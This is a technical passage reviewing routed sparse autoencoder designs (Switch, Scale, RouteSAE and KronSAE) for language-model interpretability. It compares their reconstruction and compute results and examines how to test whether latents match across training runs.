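Mudide and colleagues set α to 3. The fraction fᵢ is a count of tokens and has no gradient, so the loss acts only through the average probabilities Pᵢ. Suppose there are two experts, the router sends 75% of a batch to the first, and the average probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The balancing loss is 2 × (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1.2. Moving 0.01 of average probability from the first expert to the second lowers the loss by 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.01 = 0.01. The pressure to rebalance is thus proportional to how unevenly the router has distributed the tokens. Mudide and colleagues report that the balancing term also improved reconstruction. However, several experts may have to share a very common kind of input to keep the number of tokens per expert even.

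### What the router saves

Most of the experiments used the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and a dictionary of 24,576 latents. An ordinary TopK SAE of that width has 768 × 24,576 encoder weights and as many decoder weights, about 37.7 million in total. With 16 experts, each expert has 1,536 latents and about 2.36 million weights. The router adds 768 × 16 = 12,288 weights, so about 2.4 million parameters are active for a given token.

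That count is a little generous to both designs, because a decoder uses only the columns of the k active latents. Counting multiplications gives a similar ratio:

| Per token, k = 64 | TopK SAE | Switch SAE, 16 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in memory | 37.7 million | 37.8 million |
| Active parameters | 37.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Multiplications | 18.9 million | 1.2 million |
| Scores to store | 24,576 | 1,536 |

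The number of multiplications doesn't fall in proportion to the number of experts. With 128 experts of 192 latents each, the expert's encoder needs about 147,000 multiplications, the router 98,000 and the decoder 49,000, so the total is only about 64 times lower than for the TopK SAE. At this width, adding more experts would soon increase the total. A dictionary with millions of latents could use many more experts before that happened.

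These figures count arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and fewer operations may not shorten training. A program that scores all 24,576 latents and then zeroes the unwanted ones computes the same function but saves no operations. Even a program that skips the unselected experts must spend time grouping tokens by expert and loading each group's weights. Bistras and Johnson found that their implementation of the Gemma 4 dictionary did not train faster.

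### Equal compute and equal width

Whether a Switch SAE reconstructs better than a TopK SAE depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Mudide and colleagues ran the two obvious comparisons, training each SAE on about 820 million tokens (100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens).

The equal-compute comparison tested Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts against a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. Each expert also had 24,576 latents, so the largest Switch SAE had 196,608, but compute per token was nearly the same because only one expert ran. All three Switch SAEs had lower squared error and higher loss recovered than the TopK SAE across the values of L0 tested, and more experts gave better results. They reached the TopK SAE's final error in fewer than 20,000 steps, a fifth of the training.

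In the equal-width comparison, the Switch SAE had to divide the same 24,576 latents among its experts. It then did worse than TopK on both measures at 16, 32, 64 and 128 experts. With eight experts and k = 64, the losses in explained variance were as follows:

| Activations | TopK SAE | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, residual stream at layer 8 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 |
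| Gemma 2 2B | 0.961 | 0.955 |

An MLP output is what one feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. The Switch SAE leaves about 22% more variance unexplained than an SAE without routing on the MLP output, 18% more on the residual stream and 15% more on Gemma. The residual-stream figure is imprecise, since rounding alone would allow anything from about 9% to 29%. Routing may therefore increase unexplained variance by a fairly similar proportion in all three cases. Explained variance falls by about five percentage points on the MLP output and only 0.2 on the residual stream, partly because the residual-stream scores are close to the maximum of 1.

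Comparing SAEs of equal width isolates the effect of routing. Both SAEs have the same number of latents and use the same k, and the main difference is that the SAE without routing can choose its active latents from the whole dictionary. The previous section gave a reason why routing might still improve reconstruction, which is that a linear encoder can be more accurate inside a small expert. These results count against that as a practical benefit of the Switch SAE, because excluding useful latents harms reconstruction more than any gain in encoder accuracy helps it. The comparison can't show how much of that harm is unavoidable and how much is due to a poor router or the balancing term.

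The loss was small when few latents were active. Mudide and colleagues took this as a sign that the most useful latents for a given activation tend to be in the same expert. Another possible explanation is that several experts learn their own copies of the most important latents.

The equal-compute comparison is more practical, because it shows which design to train on a fixed compute budget. The Switch SAE has a clear advantage in this comparison, provided that memory is plentiful. The eight-expert version has about 302 million parameters, eight times as many as the TopK SAE it is compared with. But the two differ in both routing and number of latents, so the experiment doesn't show that a routed dictionary describes activations better than an unrouted one. The equal-width results suggest that a TopK SAE with 196,608 latents would have done even better, using eight times the compute per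 token.

A FLOP count also leaves out the work of labeling latents, and the winning dictionary has up to eight times as many to label. If many of them are near-copies in different experts, the dictionary has fewer distinct latents than its width suggests, and the extra width is less useful.

In the equal-width runs, the Switch SAE with 16 experts had lower error and higher loss recovered than a Gated SAE, which uses separate steps to decide which latents fire and how strongly. The Switch SAE did this with about a fifteenth of the computation. With 64 experts, it still beat an older ReLU SAE. The choice of activation rule can therefore matter more for reconstruction than whether a router has excluded most of the dictionary.

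### Several experts and one competition

With a single expert per activation, latents from different experts can never combine. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, proposed the Scale SAE to relax this restriction. Its router again computes softmax probabilities, but it selects e experts, where e is at least 2. The SAE scores every latent in the selected experts and applies one global TopK to all of them together. The reconstruction is a weighted sum:

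x̂ = Σ pᵢ W_dec,i zᵢ

The sum runs over the selected experts, and zᵢ holds the latents of expert i that remain active. The selected experts share a single limit of k active latents, so one expert may supply most of them and another none.

Xu and colleagues tested three versions, each with 24,576 latents in total: 64 experts with two active, 128 with four active, and 256 with eight active. Each version has 768 candidates per token, the same number as a Switch SAE with 32 experts, but its router can assemble many more candidate sets. The Switch SAE has 32 possible sets, while choosing two experts out of 64 gives 2,016, four out of 128 gives about 10.7 million, and eight out of 256 gives about 4 × 10¹⁴. Combining experts is a more efficient solution to the problem from the previous section, where a router that picked one expert needed a separate expert for each common combination of concepts.

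Their example is the word "apples" in a sentence about loving apples and hating oranges. The router selected eight experts. Four of the eight strongest latents came from one expert, and the researchers labelled them plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits. Two from a second expert concerned the company Apple, one from a third responded to words ending in "s", and one from a fourth had no single meaning. If the router had selected only one expert, that expert would have needed to contain all these latents for the SAE to describe the word in the same ways. The experts are only roughly specialised, though, since the first has latents for both grammar and plants.

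TopK compares the raw scores before the SAE multiplies them by pᵢ, so it can drop a latent that would have added more to the reconstruction than one it keeps. Suppose that two experts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If only one more latent can be kept, TopK will choose one in the second expert with a score of 4 over one in the first with a score of 3, although the chosen latent adds 0.4 to the reconstruction and the dropped one would have added 1.5. Training can adjust the lengths of the encoder directions to compensate for an expert's typical probability, but probabilities vary from token to token.

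### Feature scaling

The second part of the Scale SAE changes how each expert stores its encoder. Let W̄ be the average of the expert's encoder directions, repeated in every row, and let ΔW = W − W̄ be each direction's deviation from that average. The SAE then encodes with

Ŵ = W̄ + (1 + ω)ΔW

where ω is a learned number. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea from image processing, where a filter that amplifies fine detail works against blurring, so they call W̄ the low-frequency part and ΔW the high-frequency part. No frequencies are involved in the literal sense. The operation moves an expert's encoder directions away from their common average.

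For example, two latents with encoder directions (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have an average direction of (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.92. With ω = 1, the directions become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4) and the similarity drops to 0.72, so the two latents differ more in how they respond to the same activation.

In their runs, ω always settled at a positive value, which was larger when more experts were active. They read this as the SAE learning to amplify detail. But feature scaling doesn't make any new encoder possible. For any fixed ω other than −1, an ordinary encoder could learn the matrix Ŵ directly, and a scaled encoder can reproduce any ordinary one by rescaling its deviations from the average. The benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds. Changes to the deviations have a larger effect than changes to the average, which may help latents separate early on. We can't tell from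 the final value of ω alone how different the latents have become.

Tests of two alternatives support using the average, W̄. Replacing it with the identity matrix gave much higher error. A learned matrix did about as well as the average but needed more parameters.

### Where the gain comes from

On activations from layer 8 of GPT-2, the Scale SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the designs tested at every L0. Its error was 37% lower than the next-best design's at an L0 of 32, 42% lower at 64 and 43% lower at 128. The abstract reports a smaller reduction of 24% compared with existing routed SAEs.

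The large reduction in squared error brought only a small improvement in the language model's predictions, as measured by loss recovered. Xu and colleagues tested this on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions. The Scale SAE and the TopK SAE were comparable, with TopK slightly ahead when at most four latents were active and the Scale SAE ahead with eight or more. The improvement may be small partly because loss recovered is scored on a generous scale.

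The ablations suggest that the number of active experts matters more than feature scaling. Models with one active expert had high error and trained unstably. Using two active experts removed most of the problem, and adding more helped little. Models with 16 active experts did badly at some sparsity settings. Feature scaling largely fixed this, reducing these models' error by 10.9% on average. It usually helped in other set-ups too, but by less.

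The number of candidate latents may confound the first of these results. In a related analysis, the researchers kept the total at 64 experts and varied how many were active. If the ablation used the same setup, one active expert provides 384 candidates, two provide 768, and 16 provide 6,144. Going from one expert to two would then double the number of latents the SAE can choose from, which would account for some of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because the further increase to 6,144 candidates made so little difference.

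The main comparison has a more obvious weakness. To equalise compute, Xu and colleagues gave the TopK and Gated SAEs only 768 latents, one for each dimension of the activations. That is far too few if the superposition hypothesis is right. The narrowest dictionaries in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a public suite of trained SAEs, have about 4,000 latents, and some of those are for Pythia-160M, whose activations also have 768 dimensions.

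The reductions of around 40% therefore show that an SAE with 24,576 latents, of which 768 are candidates for each token, does better than one with 768 latents in total. The comparison doesn't include a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, so it is unclear whether the Scale SAE would do better than that. Compute is also matched only approximately, because a router for 256 experts adds 196,608 multiplications per token to the encoder's 589,824, an increase of a third.

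### Two papers that disagree about the Switch SAE

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the Switch SAE was no better than the TopK SAE, although it had 32 times as many latents. Mudide and colleagues had found it better at equal compute. Both papers equalise compute in the same way, by making the unrouted SAE as wide as the part of the routed SAE that runs:

| Comparison | TopK latents | Routed SAE | Candidates per token | Better reconstruction |
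|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, equal compute | 24,576 | Switch, 2 to 8 experts of 24,576 | 24,576 | Switch |
| 2024, equal width | 24,576 | Switch, 24,576 in 16 to 128 experts | 1,536 to 192 | TopK |
| 2025, equal compute | 768 | Switch, 32 experts of 768 | 768 | TopK, or no difference |
| 2025, equal compute | 768 | Scale, 24,576 in 64 to 256 experts | 768 | Scale |

The set-ups differ in the size of each expert and the amount of data it was trained on, and both could matter. In the 2024 equal-compute runs, each expert was a full-sized SAE with 32 latents per dimension, while in 2025 each had only one latent per dimension. The 2025 set-up also had more experts, so each was trained on about 1/32 of the data instead of 1/8 or more. Very small experts trained on little data might have no advantage over a single small SAE trained on all of it.

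I̶t is doubtful that this resolves the conflict.

The equal-width runs of 2024 included a Switch SAE of the same size, with 32 experts of 768 latents each, at the same layer of the same model. It recovered more of the loss than a Gated SAE with 24,576 latents. If a well-trained copy of this Switch SAE did no better than a TopK SAE with 768 latents, the TopK SAE would have to be about as good as a Gated SAE 32 times as wide.

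Xu and colleagues attribute the Switch SAE's result to duplicate latents across experts. Even if all 32 experts had learned the same 768 latents, though, the Switch SAE would roughly match the TopK SAE, apart from the factor p. Their result therefore implies that the other 31 experts contributed almost nothing. Duplication could be that complete, but a training problem could also explain the result, especially since their own one-expert models were unstable in the ablation. Mudide and colleagues, by contrast, got orderly results from 2 to 128 experts. The size of the Scale SAE's advantage over a good Switch SAE will remain uncertain until somebody trains both designs with the same code, alongside a full-width TopK SAE.

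### A router that chooses a layer

In RouteSAE, "routing" instead means that a router chooses which layer of the language model the SAE reads for each token. Most SAEs read a single layer, which the researcher chooses in advance. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and let the router choose among those from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

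The router adds up the token's activations from all these layers, computes one probability per layer from the sum, and picks the most probable layer i. A single TopK SAE with 16,384 latents then encodes pᵢxᵢ, the activation from that layer multiplied by its probability. Every latent is a candidate each time, so the encoder does as much computation as it would without a router, and a latent is zero only because it scored too low. Routing can still make a latent miss a concept, for example when the concept is clear at layer 5 but the router picks layer 10. The SAE then scores the latent on the wrong activation, whereas a Switch SAE that misses a concept because of routing doesn't score the latent.

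The training loss compares the reconstruction with pᵢxᵢ rather than xᵢ. When the router assigns a lower probability pᵢ, both the input and the target shrink, which lowers the squared error without improving the dictionary. The Switch SAE avoids this problem because its target is always the full activation.

RouteSAE's normalised reconstruction error, which divides the error by the size of the target, was about 0.18, compared with about 0.15 for a TopK SAE that read only layer 11. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because activations from several layers are more varied and harder to reconstruct. They give more weight to a second test, which replaced an activation with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed least with RouteSAE, slightly more with TopK, and still more when the layer was chosen at random.

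The random control shows that the router learned something useful about which layer to read. The comparison with TopK is less clear because RouteSAE replaces an activation at whichever layer it chooses, while TopK always replaces one at layer 11, and an error of the same size can have different effects at different depths. RouteSAE may be a good way to cover several layers with one dictionary, but its results don't show whether dividing a dictionary into experts helps or harms reconstruction.

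### Larger models and independent tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The figures for Gemma 2 2B extend the equal-width result to a model about 20 times larger. One outside group, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), also trained Switch SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with eight experts at layer 12, in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to test KronSAE, their own encoder that needs less computation, both alone and inside a Switch SAE.

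KronSAE saves computation without a router. It divides the latents into groups called heads, and each head computes m scores of one kind and n of another. Each pair of scores, u of the first kind and v of the second, produces one latent, whose value is √(uv) if both are positive and zero otherwise. A head thus gets mn latents from m + n dot products. With m = n = 4, a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 8,192 dot products, half the usual number. Every latent still gets a value before TopK selection, so all of them are candidates.

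Kurochkin and colleagues' KronSAE reduced the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. In one comparison with equal numbers of training tokens, it explained slightly more variance than TopK at an L0 of 32 (0.814 against 0.809). A Switch SAE can save far more computation, but it still has to score every latent in the chosen expert. The two methods can be combined. With eight experts and KronSAE encoders, scoring the chosen expert's 2,048 latents would take 1,024 dot products. This combination matched the plain Switch SAE in most settings and did better in some. That is evidence that other groups can train and build on the Switch SAE, but it doesn't settle whether the Switch SAE beats TopK.

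Other designs still select latents by group. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small general SAE with many expert SAEs, only a few of which run on a given input. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a gate to select the one group of latents onto which the activation projects most strongly. If a concept occupies several dimensions and a group has at least that many latents, one group can represent the whole concept, and the paper proves that the best solutions use a single group. The proof applies to an idealised objective and does not establish how well such an SAE reconstructs ordinary activations, where many concepts are present together.

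The largest language model with a routed dictionary is probably the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that Bistras and Johnson studied. Their dictionary explained more variance than their control dictionaries, but it takes its routes from the language model, so the result doesn't test a Switch SAE's learned router at that scale.

Independent benchmarks provide little evidence about routed SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard benchmark for comparing SAE designs, mentions the Switch SAE as earlier work, but none of the seven designs it compares has a router, according to Neuronpedia's list. Its developers trained 252 SAEs for the comparison, covering each design at three widths and six levels of sparsity on two language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) evaluated the same 252 SAEs with a different method, so it doesn't cover routed SAEs either.

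Large public releases also use undivided dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and a k of 50 or 100. Two of the seven models are mixtures of experts, but the release still specifies each of their SAEs by one width and one k, with no division into dictionary experts.

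## When two dictionary entries are the same feature

Xu and colleagues attribute the Switch SAE's poor results in their experiments to duplicate latents. Counting duplicates requires a test for whether two latents are the same feature. Such a test is also needed to compare the different dictionaries that two SAEs learn when trained on the same activations from different random starting points.

### Four tests of sameness

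Researchers can compare two latents by their encoder directions, which determine what they detect, or by their decoder directions, which determine what they write. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Common cutoffs are 0.7 (about 46 degrees) and 0.9 (about 26 degrees). Values this high don't arise by chance, since random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.035 (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*).

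A researcher can also check whether the two latents fire on the same inputs and whether removing either one changes the model's output in the same way.

These four tests can disagree. Suppose two latents in the toy SAE have the same decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), but one has the encoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and the other has (1, 0). They score 3.4 and 3 on the centred activation (3, 2), but 2.4 and 0 on (0, 3), so they respond to different inputs despite sharing a decoder direction. Latents with very different encoder directions can also fire on the same inputs if the things they detect always occur together.

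Different tests can disagree widely about how many latents match across runs. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits, using three random seeds. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with one in another run was above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which required the encoder and decoder directions to have the same latent as their closest match, both with cosines above 0.7.

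*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the fourth test, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the closest-matching latent from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

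In the three settings tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li re-paired the latents at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Only pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 passed, but at one DINOv2 layer, 208 of the 512 such pairs failed. Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder directions among the latents. All 640 pairs from these copies had a decoder cosine of 1, and all failed.

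A short formula shows why. If decoder directions have length 1, the difference between what two latents add at the layer, relative to what the first one adds, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of values across all tokens, and r is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't get below 0.51, even if both latents fire on the same tokens. The usual cutoff of 0.7 therefore accepts many pairs that aren't interchangeable. Li's best fitted cutoffs for predicting which pairs would pass were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

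Pairs that agreed at the layer usually agreed at the output too. One exception had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and this result held on new images. Li's SAEs had no router and were used on images, so the pass rates may not apply to language models. The formula follows from algebra and applies to any SAE whose decoder directions have length 1.

It also reveals a problem with routed dictionaries. Suppose two experts in a Switch SAE learn the same latent. The two copies never fire on the same token, so ρ is zero and the error is at least 1, however similar their directions are. The table compares this case with Li's shuffled copies.

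| Test | Shuffled copy of an SAE | Exact copies in two Switch SAE experts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar decoder direction | Same | Same |
| Similar encoder direction | Usually different | Same |
| Firing on the same inputs | Usually different | Always different |
| Same effect when removed | Different in all 640 pairs | Always different |

The behavioural tests give the right answer for the shuffled latents but a misleading one for the exact copies, and the decoder test does the reverse. The copies do the same job, each on its own share of the inputs, and the behavioural tests measure only the difference in inputs. A fairer test would replace one copy with the other and check whether the reconstruction and the model's output stay the same. Mudide et al. and Xu et al. count duplicates by cosine similarity alone.

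### Copies in different experts

Sending each activation to a single expert forces some duplication. Suppose the router sends legal text to one expert and recipes to another. Past-tense verbs occur in both, so each expert needs its own past-tense latent to reconstruct them well. Mudide and colleagues argue that no router can avoid this entirely, because however features are grouped, some from different groups can occur together.

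Repeating features across experts can waste much of a dictionary's capacity. Suppose a dictionary has 24,576 latents divided equally among 16 experts, and every expert needs the same 100 features. The experts use 1,600 latents for these features, and 1,500 of those are redundant. That leaves 23,076 distinct latents, a loss of 6%. With 128 experts, each would have only 192 latents and would use 100 of them for the shared features, leaving the dictionary with 11,876 distinct latents.

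Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a duplicate if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. A TopK SAE had no duplicates, while 5% to 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs of the same width were duplicates. The share rose with the number of experts and fell with the number of active latents. They also compared pairs of experts in a 16-expert SAE by matching each latent in one expert to its nearest neighbour in the other and averaging the cosine similarities. Every pair averaged above 0.2, the value for random blocks of a TopK SAE. Some pairs were highly similar, but one expert had little in common with most of the others.

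When latents are near-copies of each other, one of them is still needed. If 10% of the latents have a near-copy and the copies come in pairs, 5% of the dictionary is wasted. If each duplicated feature has a copy in all 16 experts, 9.4% is wasted. Mudide and colleagues' estimate that strict duplicates waste up to 10% of capacity is therefore an upper limit.

Duplication of this size probably explains only part of the Switch SAE's disadvantage at equal width. Even if unexplained variance were inversely proportional to the number of distinct latents, losing 10% of them would raise it by only 11%, while the measured increase on GPT-2's residual stream was roughly 18%. Partial overlap between latents, which falls below the 0.9 cutoff, could account for some of the rest, as could the Switch SAE's inability to combine latents from different experts.

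In a Switch SAE with eight experts and about 65,000 latents, encoder directions from the same expert formed clusters, while decoder directions were more spread out. Mudide and colleagues saw this using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps close neighbours together where possible. Training may explain the clusters, because each step changes an encoder direction by a multiple of the centred activation on which the latent fired. If an expert receives similar activations, all its encoder directions may pick up a common component. Two latents in different experts could then have the same decoder direction but noticeably different encoder directions, so a test that requires both to match would miss some duplicates. It would still catch others, because the encoder plot also had tight groups containing latents from several experts.

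Xu and colleagues designed the Scale SAE, which runs several experts for each activation, partly to reduce this duplication. They define redundancy as the share of latents whose highest cosine similarity to any other latent exceeds 0.9, and the abstract reports a 99% reduction compared with existing routed SAEs. In the detailed results, redundancy is much lower with two or more active experts than with one, and feature scaling reduces it further, by over 50% at an L0 of 16. It isn't clear from these results which comparison gives the 99% figure.

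A 99% reduction can still free only a small part of the dictionary. If 10% of 24,576 latents had near-copies, the reduction would bring their number from about 2,460 to 25, but the dictionary would gain fewer than 2,500 distinct latents. The definition of redundancy also doesn't specify whether the cosines are between encoder or decoder directions. Feature scaling pushes an expert's encoder directions apart, so if the cosines are between those, scaling could account for part of the reduction without changing what the latents add to the output.

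Xu and colleagues also measured how many active latents each pair of verbs shared. When several experts were active, they took low overlap as a sign of diverse latents. Overlap was also low in the one-expert models, but they attributed this to redundancy, because similar verbs activated different copies of the same latents. Researchers therefore can't use overlap in firing to tell a diverse dictionary from a duplicated one unless they also compare the latents' directions.

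Another proposal is to add an expert that is always active. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how DeepSeekMoE does this in language models. Its shared experts process every token and learn common knowledge, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Mudide and colleagues list DeepSeekMoE among the designs that future SAEs could borrow from. In the invented example, a shared expert would store the 100 common latents once, and the 16 routed experts would divide the other 24,476 among them. Each token would have about 1,630 candidates instead of 1,536, so removing all the duplication would take about 6% more encoder computation. However, a feature needed by only three of the 16 experts would not suit the shared expert, and those three would probably each still learn it.

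*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) provides indirect evidence for this idea. It replaces a language model's feed-forward layers with layers made of many experts. These layers learned to use a shared expert without being designed to, and the remaining experts specialised in particular themes and linguistic patterns. But changing one setting removed the shared expert with little loss of accuracy, so the layers didn't need one.

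### Matching latents across training runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 12 in another. To compare two runs, a researcher first has to pair up their latents. The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, but several latents may then be matched to the same one.

The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has cosine similarities of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while latent B has 0.85 with C and 0.1 with D. Both A and B are closest to C. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.0, but pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.65, so the algorithm picks the second pairing.

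Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm twice for each pair of SAEs, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The share of latents that met this test was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M.

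Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well, with a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

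Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. The share of matched latents fell when they made the dictionary wider or raised k, and rose when they trained longer. Older SAEs that penalize the size of the code were more repeatable than TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that had at least one latent whose decoder cosine similarity with it was 0.7 or more. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

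The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the difference doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Paulo and Belrose also require encoder directions to match, which Gerasimov and colleagues ignore, and the models, layers and widths differ too. The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairing doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched nearly the same latents.

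Removing stable latents damaged explained variance and next-token prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%).

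An unstable latent may still belong to a subspace that recurs across training runs. Suppose that the SAE from one run covers a three-dimensional part of activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the SAE from another run covers it with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so a cutoff of 0.7 gives no matches, even though both sets span the same subspace.

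Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, though, as they acknowledge, not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of around 60% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for stable latents, so the shared subspace is still very large.

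These results weaken the case that a latent corresponds to a feature, meaning a direction in the language model. If a subspace recurs but its individual directions do not, the subspace is more likely than those directions to be something the model contains, and a latent inside it is partly an accident of training.

### Making latents more repeatable

Changing the activation rule improves stability but can worsen reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on its values, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar L0. More data also helps, but in their main setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

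They also built a more repeatable dictionary from several unstable ones. They collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE of the usual width. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs first. Further training also made some of the latents less repeatable again, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

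Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test from under 2% to about 35%. But the percentages cover only latents that had not collapsed, and with the penalty only about 1,700 of 16,384 survived at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the percentages. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

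Other researchers have tied dictionary directions to typical examples from the data, given latents a fixed order of importance, or trained several SAEs together and rewarded agreement. These methods can make runs agree without making the latents more faithful to the language model. For example, an SAE that always started from the same weights would be perfectly repeatable regardless of how faithful its latents were.

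### Whether routed dictionaries recur

Nobody appears to have tested whether a routed SAE learns the same latents from different seeds. The comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov et al. cover several activation rules but no dictionary with a router. Neither Mudide et al. nor Xu et al. report a comparison between seeds.

Existing results allow only a rough prediction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE had strict matches in the reference for 2% of its latents after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions were already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index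 in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same weights. Runs from different seeds might agree even less.

In the Switch SAEs of Mudide and colleagues, each expert was trained on only about 51 million tokens when there were 16 experts, and about 6.4 million when there were 128. Having less data per expert should make latents less repeatable. But each expert also has fewer latents, and smaller dictionaries tend to be more stable, so the net effect of adding experts is hard to predict.

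Two runs might also differ in how the router divides the inputs, even if they find similar directions. Suppose one run sends all text about coffee to a single expert, which learns one coffee latent. Another run sends recipes and café reviews to different experts, and each learns a coffee latent. One-to-one matching would pair the first run's latent with one of these two and leave the other unmatched, so it would look like a new feature. Nearest-neighbour matching would avoid that mistake but still miss that the latents can be active on different inputs.

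A researcher could test whether the partition itself recurs by sending the same tokens through both routers and counting how many tokens each pair of experts, one from each router, has in common. The Hungarian algorithm would then pair the experts to maximise the total number of shared tokens. If two runs with 16 equally used experts agreed on 80% of tokens after pairing, the partition would be largely the same. Unrelated partitions would agree on only slightly more than one token in 16.

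*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a vision model with routed experts that learns from several other vision models, its teachers. After its developers aligned the experts with the Hungarian algorithm, the pattern of teachers and preferred experts was much the same for every seed. The teachers give that model a natural way to divide the work, which a Switch SAE lacks. The Switch SAE's load-balancing term may even make the division more arbitrary, because there may be many equally good ways to split a common kind of input between experts.

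Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different fractions of the data approach the same latents, apart from their order, as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds a best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. A routed SAE breaks the second assumption if different partitions lead to different latents but equally good reconstructions. In that case, more data may not make its runs agree.

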